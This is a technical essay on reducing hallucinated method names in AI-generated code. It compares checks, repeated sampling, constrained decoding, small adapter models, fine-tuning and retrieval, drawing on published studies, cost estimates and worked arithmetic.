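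### Hardware and staff

T-Tech's final training runs would cost only about $18,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. They used 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 57 hours of supervised fine-tuning, then for 28, 40 and 62 hours to train the three experts, a total of 5,984 chip-hours. The estimate excludes trial runs and the cost of generating 1.5 million tool-calling examples with a larger model.

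Running the model costs more. T-Tech uses 16 to 48 chips, depending on demand, which would cost $35,000 to $105,000 a month at the same assumed price.

Google's approach would be much more expensive to copy, although Kini and colleagues do not give its cost. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 32 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the training would take around 130,000 chip-hours and cost about $400,000. A larger model would cost proportionally more.

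Staff may well be the largest expense for a company on T-Tech's scale. The T-Tech paper has 14 authors and the Google paper 18, though these counts don't show how long each person worked. T-Tech also employed professional annotators and subject experts to check data. Even five specialists at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, more than fifty times the price of the final training runs. T-Tech can spread such costs over 116 million requests a month, which a company with one ledger library and 200 engineers could not do.

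### How many teams train models

Only six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used tuned models, five with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Seventeen teams relied on closed models. The other three chose open-weight models for reasons like T-Tech's, such as the cost of handling many requests or rules against sharing data. Speed may have been another reason to train, since three of the four teams with strict response-time limits had tuned their models.

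Fine-tuning is more common in larger surveys, but the reported share varies. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 57% said their organisations did not fine-tune models. In May and June 2026, Notion and two partners surveyed 1,053 people who build with AI. Of these, 26% used fine-tuning and 22% used reinforcement learning, while 80% adjusted prompts and 49% used retrieval.

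The Notion survey also found that 54% used open-weight models and 17% used fine-tuned versions of them. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), another account of the same survey, puts open-weight use at 45%. Both report that more than 90% of open-weight users also used closed models. The 2025 edition of the Amplify Partners report found that 41% of respondents fine-tuned models. The drop to 26% may be real, but different questions or respondents could also explain it. All these surveys come from companies that sell to or invest in AI developers, and their respondents probably work with AI more than most software teams do.

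Hallucination was the most common complaint in the 2026 survey. 61% of respondents chose it when asked to pick up to three ways in which agents fail or frustrate them most. To control their agents, 73% required human approval and 47% used retrieval or other ways of grounding answers in documents.

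## Working with a frozen model: checks, repeated sampling and constrained output

A company can keep `markPaid()` out of its software without changing a model's weights, either by rejecting code that contains it or by preventing the model from writing the name. Many of these methods need only the model's text, so they work with black-box access. Others need token probabilities or control over how the model picks each token.

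### How small errors add up

Even a model that is usually right needs checking when its output has many parts. Suppose a workflow definition has 20 elements, each with a 98% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole definition is correct is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one definition in three therefore contains at least one error. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for industrial documents such as parts lists, but warn that real errors are not independent. One misread requirement can cause errors in every element that depends on it. With each element still correct 98% of the time, the share of error-free definitions could range from 60%, if no definition has more than one error, to 98%, if all 20 elements always fail together.

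A check helps even if it misses many errors. If it catches half of them and someone fixes those, the accuracy of each element rises to 99% and the share of flawless definitions rises to 82%.

### Checking the finished code

The easiest check is often a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. In a language such as Java, every variable has a declared type. If the code calls `markPaid()` on `invoice`, which is declared as an `Invoice`, and that type has no such method, the compiler rejects the program.

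Python determines most types only when the program runs, so a company needs a separate tool for static analysis, or examining code without running it. If a function declares that its argument is an `Invoice`, a type checker such as Pyright can report the missing method. Without that declaration, `invoice` could be any kind of object, and the checker usually won't report an error.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Pyright, a similar checker called Mypy, and a set of rules they generated from library documentation. The tools detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the tool, the model and the benchmark. The researchers then inspected 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand to see how many static analysis could plausibly catch.

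| Share of inspected hallucinations | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy or Pyright flagged the code | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Mypy or Pyright flagged it for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Static analysis could plausibly catch it | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Checkers could therefore catch at most 77% of the errors, and the tools caught well under that. Some errors depend on data the checker does not have, such as a column that mixes numbers and text. False alarms were also common, with between half and two thirds of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged containing no error. If a company caught 77% of the errors and fixed all of those, about 91% of the 20-element definitions would be flawless.

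These figures come from public Python libraries and older models. A company has an advantage with its own code because it can add type declarations and compile a complete list of its functions. It can also check package names, but it should use its own list of approved packages, since a public registry may already contain malicious packages under names that models invented.

When a check fails, software can send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again. In the earlier example with eight equally likely names, a model that never repeats a rejected name would reach `settle()` after 4.5 attempts on average. This assumes the library has no methods with the other seven names. If it also has a `close()` method that archives an invoice without recording payment, the compiler will accept that too, and the model has an even chance of trying it before `settle()`. Catching this mistake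 requires a test that checks whether the payment was recorded.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini repair faulty programs using the checkers' reports. After repair with Pyright's reports, 82.1% of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs ran, up from 76.8%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Invented features made up a much smaller share of the remaining errors on DS-1000, but on the other two benchmarks their share fell little or rose. o3-mini did about as well without the reports. A newer model would probably make better repairs, but a program can run and still produce the wrong result.

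### Choosing among repeated answers

A compiler can't check a statement about when an invoice counts as overdue. One alternative is to ask the model several times. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can differ. A parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero makes the answers more consistent, but the model may just give the same wrong answer every time.

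Minimum Bayes risk selection is a way to choose one answer from several. Let L(y, ŷ) be the loss from giving answer ŷ when the right answer is y. The expected loss, or risk, is

R(ŷ) = Σ P(y) × L(y, ŷ)

where P(y) is the probability that y is right, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method uses the model's own samples in their place. If U = 1 − L measures how similar two answers are, the lowest risk belongs to the answer with the highest average similarity to all N samples:

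score(ŷ) = (1/N) × Σ U(cᵢ, ŷ)

Suppose a model answers the invoice question three times:

- A: An invoice is overdue 30 days after its date.
- B: Invoices become overdue once 30 days have passed.
- C: An invoice is overdue 60 days after delivery.

Let the similarity be 0.9 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself.

| Answer | Calculation | Score |
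|---|---|---|
| A | (1 + 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 3 | 0.77 |
| B | (0.9 + 1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 | 0.73 |
| C | (0.4 + 0.3 + 1) ÷ 3 | 0.57 |

The system returns A, but it would abstain if it required a score of at least 0.8. The calculation does not depend on which answer is true, so if the company's rule is 60 days after delivery, the method rejects the only correct answer.

Meta uses a version of this method, called HUMBR, to turn legal text into specifications for engineers. HUMBR combines two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and one on shared wording (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*). The deployed system takes 16 answers, one from each of four models at each of four temperatures, and abstains if the best score is below 0.8.

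In tests on public benchmarks, HUMBR chose from eight sampled answers and did not abstain. On questions about common misconceptions, 80.3% of its choices were true and informative, compared with 69.5% for a single answer. A selector given the correct answers reached 81.5%, so HUMBR was close to the best possible result from those samples. In classifying contract clauses, HUMBR raised balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, from 34.0% to 50.2%. The selector given the correct answers reached 67.1%, because the right answer was often among the samples but was not the one closest to the rest.

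At Meta, two legal experts compared HUMBR's drafts with human drafts without knowing which was which. HUMBR won 30 of the comparisons on which the experts agreed and lost 7. Its rate of contradictions with the source text was 2.5%, against 4.7% for the human drafts, but its rate of references that the source did not support was 25.2%, against 12.4%, often because a model had calculated a figure that the law only implied. The human drafts also lost points for missing key sections, partly because lawyers define a term once for a whole document and the experts saw only isolated passages. Because the study compared HUMBR with people rather than with a single model answer, it does not measure how much the selection step reduced hallucination in deployment.

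### When the samples agree on a falsehood

Repeated sampling detects guessing only if the guesses differ. If a model picks at random among eight equally likely names, three samples all agree less than 2% of the time, so disagreement usually reveals the guessing. If it writes the wrong name, `markPaid()`, 90% of the time, three samples all agree on it 73% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers can push a model from the first case towards the second, as the arithmetic in the second explanation showed. Its guesses would then be harder to detect by repeated sampling, even if it had lost no knowledge.

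Fang and colleagues estimate the chance that a system accepts a false answer when it samples four answers from each of four models. Each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the system accepts an answer if at least 70% of the 16 samples support it. If all the errors are independent, the chance of accepting a false answer is about 1 in 100 million. If answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

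The estimate still assumes that different models' errors are independent. This seems unsafe for code, since Churilov found that five models from several vendors invented 104 of the same package names. A 10% error rate is also far too optimistic for private method names that are missing from the context.

Freeman and colleagues found a related problem when they had GPT-5 write a software project plan repeatedly until two consecutive plans had a similarity of at least 0.85. GPT-5 rated the final plan better than the first in 75 of 100 trials and worse in 7. But some pairs passed the threshold even though only one plan included the automated build and release system, and two plans could also share the same omission. Because the same model wrote, compared and judged the plans, its ratings are weak evidence that the plans became more accurate.

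### Comparing different models

Using models from several vendors should make some shared errors less likely. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system that puts reworded versions of a question to several models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. Each comparison scores 0 if the new answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if the result is inconclusive. The system flags sentences with a high average score. Another model rewrites the flagged sentences, then revises the whole answer for coherence.

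In one example, the system flagged a sentence in a short biography that had the computer scientist Leslie Lamport receiving his doctorate from Berkeley. It changed the university to Brandeis and kept most of the original facts.

On a benchmark of answers with known errors, FINCH-ZK flagged 53.1% of the false sentences, and 45.8% of its flags were right. An existing method that samples a single model flagged 54.1%, and 41.2% of its flags were right. Comparing models therefore reduced false alarms slightly but caught no more errors. It helped more with correcting answers, raising Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions from 71.7% to 75.8%, or about eight more correct answers. When the extra samples all came from Claude, accuracy did not change.

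The full process cost about 40 times as much as a single answer, or 39 cents instead of 1 cent. A version with fewer samples and combined judging cost about 12 times as much, and detection alone could cost as little as eight times as much. Those prices may be acceptable for checking a contract but hardly for checking every line of code. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that different models may repeat the same false content, and they leave code generation to future work. None of the vendors' models has seen the ledger library's `settle()`, so querying more of them only produces more guesses.

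### Small models that rank answers or write prompts

A company can also train a small model of its own to guide the large one. In Sun and colleagues' BBOX-ADAPTER, the frozen model proposes several versions of the next sentence, and a small model with 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights scores them. The system keeps the best few and asks the frozen model to continue from there. The combined probability of an answer y to a request x is

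p(y | x) ∝ p_frozen(y | x) × exp(g(x, y))

where g is the small model's score. Suppose the frozen model writes `settle()` 20% of the time and other names 80% of the time. If the small model scores `settle()` at 2 and everything else at 0, the weight of `settle()` becomes 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 against 0.8 for the rest, which raises its probability to 65%. But if the frozen model never writes `settle()`, its weight stays at zero whatever the score.

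Sun and colleagues trained adapters for GPT-3.5 and compared them with OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning.

| Test | GPT-3.5 alone | With the best adapter | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) | 66.6% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77.0% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 72.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% |

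Fine-tuning was clearly better on two of the four tests, but it cost much more. On StrategyQA, training cost $153, compared with about $3.50 for an adapter. The adapter also raised the StrategyQA score of a different model, Mixtral-8x7B, by four points without retraining, though it hardly changed the mathematics score. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and all four tests are public, so the results are better evidence that the method works than of how much it would improve a 2026 model.

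Sayana and colleagues trained a small model to write instructions for a frozen one. The small model proposes several prompts, the frozen model tries each one on sample tasks, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful prompts more likely. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 73.9% to 91.3% on tasks that required several calls to a shop's software, and from 65.3% to 83.3% on similar tasks with an airline's software. The learned prompts made the model follow a strict order of steps and look up data before acting on it. The researchers simplified the benchmark by putting everything the model needed from the customer into the first message, and they measured completed tasks rather than hallucinations.

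Both methods usually need examples with known answers, so they don't fully avoid the shortage of training data. Sun and colleagues, however, did nearly as well when GPT-4 picked the good answers. The prompts can also become less effective when the vendor replaces a model. Sayana and colleagues trained a prompt writer with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its prompts raised Flash's score on a logic task by 28 points but raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 7.5.

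### Reading token probabilities

With grey-box access, a company can look for signs of hesitation in a single answer. The usual measure is entropy. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A choice between eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and another 3%, the entropy is only about 0.2 bits.

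*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) starts with the average entropy of the tokens in an answer. This average can hide a single guess. If one token in a 60-token program has an entropy of 3 bits and the rest have 0.05, the average is only about 0.1 bits. The researchers therefore used answers marked right or wrong to train a simple statistical model that also uses the highest entropy values.

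The detector's score is how often it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 82 to 86% on the general-knowledge questions used for training and 65 to 73% on another set. It also scored 82 to 94% at recognising answers written without the necessary page of a financial report, though this test used only 50 questions about one report. This last use may suit companies best, because a high suspicion rating could trigger another search before anyone sees the answer.

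The method adds almost no computation and needs the probabilities of only about the ten most likely tokens at each position. Moslonka and colleagues report that OpenAI's API returned up to 20 in 2025, but access to these probabilities varies by vendor.

Entropy misses falsehoods that a model has learned well, such as the charting function's old name. It can also be high when a model has several likely ways to word the same answer, and programs involve many harmless choices, such as variable names. Moslonka and colleagues tested short answers from models with 8 to 24 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the detector would work on long programs from much larger models.

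### Restricting the next token

The most direct way to prevent an invented name is to make it impossible to write. MARIN, the remedy that Chen and colleagues developed in the Huawei study, first analyses the project to find which methods are valid at the point where the model has to write a call. It arranges their names in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two names continue with different tokens. Suppose invoices have three methods, `settle()`, `send()` and `setDueDate()`:

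```
invoice.
├── settle
├── send
└── set ── DueDate
```

At each step, the model gives every token a probability, and MARIN removes the tokens that do not continue a branch of the tree. Suppose the model gives "mark" a probability of 60%, "settle" 15%, "send" 5% and "set" 5%, with the other 15% spread over other tokens. Only "settle", "send" and "set" are on the tree, so "settle" now has 15 of the 25 points left, or 60%, and the model writes it. Because `settle()` takes no arguments in this example, MARIN then allows only empty brackets. If the model had written "set", it could only have continued with "DueDate".

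On 109 samples from Huawei's internal projects, MARIN reduced hallucinated calls from about 60% with ordinary retrieval to about 25%. The share of calls that exactly matched the original code rose from about 35% to about 60%. MARIN added about 0.03 seconds per call.

Much of MARIN's benefit came from the prompt, which lists the valid methods and outlines the related files. On public Java projects, in tests where the call came early in a function, six open models hallucinated about 70% of calls when given only the unfinished function. Adding the project information to the prompt reduced this to about 29%, and restricting which tokens the models could generate reduced it further to about 17%. A customer with black-box access could therefore try to reproduce nearly four fifths of the improvement by putting the same information in the prompt.

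MARIN guarantees a valid name but not the right one, as the remaining 17% shows. If the model had given "send" a higher probability than "settle", MARIN would have produced `invoice.send()`, which might email the customer a bill they have already paid. A compiler would reject `markPaid()` but accept this call. The restriction can also make the model output a method name when none of the available methods fits.

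An incomplete list causes the opposite problem by blocking valid code. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues restricted three small open models with rules generated from public documentation, library hallucinations fell in six of nine comparisons and rose in three. The share of correct programs fell in six of the nine. For example, the rules blocked `tf.int32`, a valid TensorFlow data type, because the documentation did not list it. They also missed invented options for objects the program imported by name. MARIN avoids some of these problems by analysing the project itself.

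A customer can't run MARIN through a text interface, because MARIN has to act after the model scores the possible tokens and before it picks one. This happens on the vendor's machines for every token, and the customer receives only the finished text. Seeing the probabilities afterwards would not help, because the tokens would already be chosen. The customer can instead reject an invalid answer and ask again. If a quarter of the model's attempts at a call use a valid name, getting a valid one takes four attempts on average. But a program with five such calls would have all five valid only about once in a thousand attempts, so it is better to check and repair each call separately.

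Some vendors offer part of this control through enforced output schemas. The customer sends the required format with the request, and the vendor's software blocks tokens that would violate that format. For the ledger library, a schema could require a `method` field with the value `settle`, `send`, `setDueDate` or `none_of_these`. Ordinary code would then turn the choice into a call. Unlike MARIN's tree, this schema would let the model abstain, by choosing `none_of_these`.

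This suits workflow definitions and tool calls, where the company knows the permitted steps and fields in advance. It suits ordinary programs less well, because the valid methods change from line to line and a fixed schema can't adapt to them as MARIN does. A schema also doesn't constrain the content of free-text fields, so a model can choose `settle` correctly and still make up the reason for the payment.

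## Whether fine-tuning would reduce hallucination

Lack of access to the weights matters little if fine-tuning would not have stopped the model from writing `markPaid()`. Whether fine-tuning would help depends on its purpose. A company may want to add new facts to the weights, so that the model writes `settle()` without seeing the manual, or to change the model's behaviour, so that it follows a format, calls tools correctly or answers "I don't know" when the manual is missing. Fine-tuning has worked much better for changing behaviour than for adding facts, although small models did learn an unfamiliar library in one recent study.

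### What happens when a model learns unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already recall. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt and the randomness of the answers, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were not in the training set. A lower score therefore meant that the model was worse at recalling what it had learned before fine-tuning.

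The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test score usually peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After fifty passes, it had learned all the examples. When half of the training examples were unknown, its test accuracy had by then fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

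The researchers summarised the effect in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. When half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four points (8.3 × 0.5), close to the drop above. Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after fifty passes.

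Errors also rose on kinds of questions the training did not include. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. If so, stopping training early may mean the model hasn't learned `settle()`, but continuing may make it get more public facts wrong. The experiment used one model and short factual questions, so it does not establish how much fine-tuning would increase errors in code.

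### Memorising a name without being able to use it

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the hosted fine-tuning that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. For one test, they made up new names for functions and classes in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. They trained each model on questions about the new names, then asked it to write a line of code that used them. The other tests used recent news, invented people and revised medical guidelines. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

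| Material | Training questions answered correctly | Reworded or applied questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news | 100% | 73% |
| Invented people | 97% | 48% |
| Revised medical guidelines | 76% | 40% |
| Renamed functions and classes | 98% | 10% |

Results were worst on coding tasks. In one case, the function `chi2` had been renamed `chi_squared`. The tuned GPT-4o gave the new name when asked the training question, but wrote `chi2_stat` when asked for code. The training had led it to invent a function, although it had previously known the right one.

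The two Gemini 1.5 models learned almost nothing, and often still answered that they didn't know of the person. Wu and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, and Google has since replaced both models, so the result is poor evidence about tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal, S and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested a model on a real software library, although the model dates from 2023. The researchers trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about the Lamini library. The model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled the training questions. The researchers then checked 39 function and parameter names in four stages, and a name had to pass each stage to reach the next.

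| Test | Names that reveal their purpose, such as `cancel_job` (23) | Other names, such as `improve` (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the name does | 20 passed | 3 passed |
| Give the name that fits a task | 9 passed | 0 passed |
| Pick the name from five similar ones | 1 passed | 0 passed |
| Recognise a similarity to a function on another platform | 0 passed | 0 passed |

An untuned model could describe `cancel_job`, so the 20 passes in the first row are weak evidence of learning. The third row is more informative, because random choice would have picked the right name about twice in nine attempts. Porwal and colleagues did not report results for the untuned model, and 39 names is a small sample. Still, a company with many names like `improve` should not take good answers to familiar questions as proof that a tuned model has learned the company's library.

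### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning and retrieval on the same facts. They continued pretraining three open models on Wikipedia articles about events after the models' training data ended, then asked 910 four-option multiple-choice questions. In a second version of the training, they added ten paraphrases of each passage.

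| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained on the articles and paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval without training | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval with paraphrase training | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better than fine-tuning, and adding fine-tuning to retrieval made the results worse. But the test suited retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage that the search could find. Ordinary searches of the ndonnx and numba-cuda documentation, described earlier, found at most 23% of the functions a task needed. Mathav Raj J and colleagues also cite a study of agricultural questions in which fine-tuning gave more accurate and succinct answers than retrieval, at a high initial cost.

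Accuracy rose for all three models with each paraphrase that Ovadia and colleagues added. They conclude that a model must be trained on a new fact in many wordings, because it can memorise one sentence without learning the fact it states.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

A possible mechanism involves attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people, so that they knew exactly which facts were familiar to the model.

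The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about one attribute, such as degree subjects, using only unfamiliar people, while questions about the other attributes still used familiar people. Accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half compared with a model trained only on familiar people. The model's attention to the person's name also fell, so its answers depended more on the rest of the question. Penalizing changes to the attention outputs reduced hallucination, which suggests that the shift in attention is part of the cause.

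Training on unfamiliar facts reduced performance by 16.6% on tasks worded like the training examples but different in meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. A company that trains on thousands of requests beginning "Write Python code that" might therefore see more errors when engineers use the same phrase to ask for public code, though the experiment did not include programming.

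Dang and colleagues also found a simple remedy, ending the training with facts the model already knows. When these facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on familiar people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing them in at random worked less well. A company could try ending its training with examples from public software libraries. But the main tests measured how well the model kept its old facts, so a company would also need to check that it kept the new ones. Most of the results are for the one small model, with supporting checks on models of up to 32 billion weights.

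### Training on an unfamiliar library

The best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to use a library comes from Zhang and colleagues. Small models failed most of their ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks even when given exact specifications. The researchers concluded that the models needed training in using the functions, and that someone would have to create the exercises because private libraries have few public examples.

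Simply asking a model for exercises did not work well. They gave DeepSeek-V3 the full ndonnx documentation and asked for 200 tasks with solutions. Nearly three quarters of the solutions used fewer than four of the library's functions, and 46% had obvious runtime errors. Their method, PriCoder, builds the exercises up in steps:

1. The software picks one to five functions, favouring those that appear in few examples so far, and a model writes a task and a solution from their specifications.
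2. Once there are enough simple examples, the software picks two or three at a time and the model combines them into a new task.
3. The software discards any example whose code has a syntax error or fails tests that the model wrote. A judge model then rejects unrealistic tasks and solutions that don't do what the task asks.

Most of the discarded examples failed the tests. Only 15 to 44% of the examples that reached the tests passed, depending on the model. Of 100 accepted examples that the researchers inspected, 99 were valid. Each model generated its own training set of 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda, and was then trained on it once with LoRA at rank 16. The next table compares the trained models, which were given no documentation during evaluation, with the original models. The figures are averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

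| | Original, no specifications | Original, exact specifications | Trained, no specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx: calls to functions that do not exist | 26.3% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| ndonnx: tasks solved with one attempt | 19.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| numba-cuda: calls to functions that do not exist | 8.3% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| numba-cuda: tasks solved with one attempt | 11.6% | 18.7% | 27.8% |

Training removed most of the invented functions, but supplying exact specifications removed slightly more. Training did better at producing working code, especially for numba-cuda. The comparison also favors the specifications, because no real search would supply exactly the right ones every time.

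The models learned the library itself, not just the style of the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one library and tested it on the other, its success rate stayed at about 23% on ndonnx and fell from 16.0% to 12.6% on numba-cuda. The effect of training on a private library on the models' success rates on two public programming benchmarks ranged from a tiny gain to a loss of about six points.

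Generating the ndonnx examples and training a model cost only about $370 to $660, based on 125 to 219 chip-hours at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The training itself took less than 45 minutes. The examples can also be reused for other models: training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on examples written by the 7-billion-weight version raised its ndonnx score from 24.6% to 53.2%. A company whose tuned model is retired could therefore skip generating examples, the most expensive step, when it trains the replacement.

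A company with black-box access can use such examples too. In another test, the weights stayed unchanged and the prompt included the four most similar examples. On both libraries, this gave Qwen about three quarters of the improvement from training. Llama 3.1 8B got 38% of the improvement on ndonnx and 59% on numba-cuda. A stronger model might make better use of the examples, but the study tested only these two.

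### Using training and retrieval together

A trained model can still benefit from documentation. With exact specifications in the prompt, the trained models solved 49.5% of ndonnx tasks and 31.5% of numba-cuda tasks, more than with training or specifications alone. Documentation retrieved by real searches helped much less. On ndonnx, the simplest retrieval method reduced the trained Llama model's success rate from 32.3% to 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the retrieved functions were irrelevant and the models had trained without any documentation in the prompt.

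The obvious remedy for the second problem is to include search results, some of them irrelevant, in the training examples, so that the model can practise telling useful documents from useless ones. ServiceNow, a business software company, also combined training with retrieval in the workflow generator that Béchard and Ayala described in 2024. This approach suits workflow definitions because training can teach their format, which changes slowly, while retrieval can supply the current list of available steps, which may change every week. Singh and colleagues propose a system that divides the work in a similar way.

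### Teaching a model to abstain

Training a model to admit ignorance doesn't require it to learn new facts. Gekhman and colleagues tried this by replacing the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". Their figures work out as follows, as shares of all test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
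| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers, fifty passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, fifty passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the change avoided about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost about 7 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is almost certainly true when an engineer would have to debug the wrong code. The change also prevented most of the damage from long training, since the model no longer had to learn answers it did not know.

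Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different method, reinforcement learning, in the experiments described under the second explanation. T-Tech also reduced unwarranted tool calls by adding examples in which the right tool was missing. These results make teaching a model to abstain one of the better-supported reasons to fine-tune.

Private code makes the training data easier to prepare. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question to find out whether the model could already answer it, but a company can assume that a general model hasn't learned its method names. It could train the model on requests about the ledger library that leave out the manual, with "I can't find this method" as the correct response. It would need an equal number of requests that include the manual, with working code as the correct response, or the model might learn to refuse every question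 about invoices. No study here tested this on private code, and a frozen model that follows instructions well might respond the same way if the prompt told it to.

### Why the results conflict

The amount and variety of the training data explain much of the disagreement. In FineTuneBench, a model trained on one question about each renamed function, repeated up to 20 times. In PriCoder's ndonnx data, each of the 179 functions appeared in about 400 different programs on average. With the same ratio of examples to functions, the ledger library's 1,000 methods would need about 112,000 examples. The 5,000 pairs estimated earlier would provide five per method, which is closer to the ratio in PriCoder's smallest useful set, 1,000 examples for ndonnx. Training on that set raised the share of tasks DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved within five attempts from 33% to 51%, and training on the full 20,000 examples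 raised it to 65%.

The form of the training data also matters. FineTuneBench trained models to state a name and tested whether they could write code with it, while PriCoder trained them on the same kind of task as the test. A library's source code is not enough to teach a model to use the library. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen to reproduce each function's implementation from its signature and description, its success rate on numba-cuda fell from 16.0% to 2.4%. The test required code that calls the library's functions, which the model had not practised writing in this training.

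Continued pretraining has had mixed results for similar reasons. It helped little when Ovadia and colleagues used each article in its original wording, and more when they added paraphrases. Dang and colleagues used up to 50 rewordings of each biography to make the facts familiar before they trained on questions. Google also began with continued pretraining to make Gemini for Google, but used about a trillion tokens. For a smaller company, varying the wording is probably a higher priority than choosing the type of training.

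Adapter size seems less important at this scale. PriCoder succeeded with rank 16, while Porwal and colleagues got poor results with rank 64. The rank-8 adapter described earlier takes up 17 megabytes, and a list of 1,000 method signatures would probably take up less than 0.1 megabytes. Adapter size could still limit a company that wanted to train on millions of files, which is why Google updated all the weights.

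The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Gekhman and colleagues looked for damage to what the model already knew, while Zhang and colleagues mainly measured how well the model used a new library. A fine-tuned model could invent fewer private methods and still make more mistakes about public ones.

### The comparison that would answer the question

None of these studies compared fine-tuning with retrieval and checks using the same frontier model, private task and budget. Google's trial with 29,000 developers came closest in scale, but it did not compare its tuned model with better retrieval. The other studies used small or outdated models.

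A company could run the comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it can tune or use as it is. One team would spend the budget on documentation, search and a compiler check that sends errors back to the model. The other would spend it on generating examples and training the model on them, with the same compiler check. A third version would combine the tuned model with search. The budget should cover a full year, including engineers' time and the cost of retraining when the library or the base model changes.

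The tasks should come from private code written after the training data was collected, and some should use methods that the company has since renamed. The company would count errors and refusals as in the test proposed earlier, and also try each version on public libraries to check for the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found. It would need roughly 430 tasks per version, about twice as many as in the earlier proposed test, to reliably distinguish an invention rate of 5% from one of 10%.
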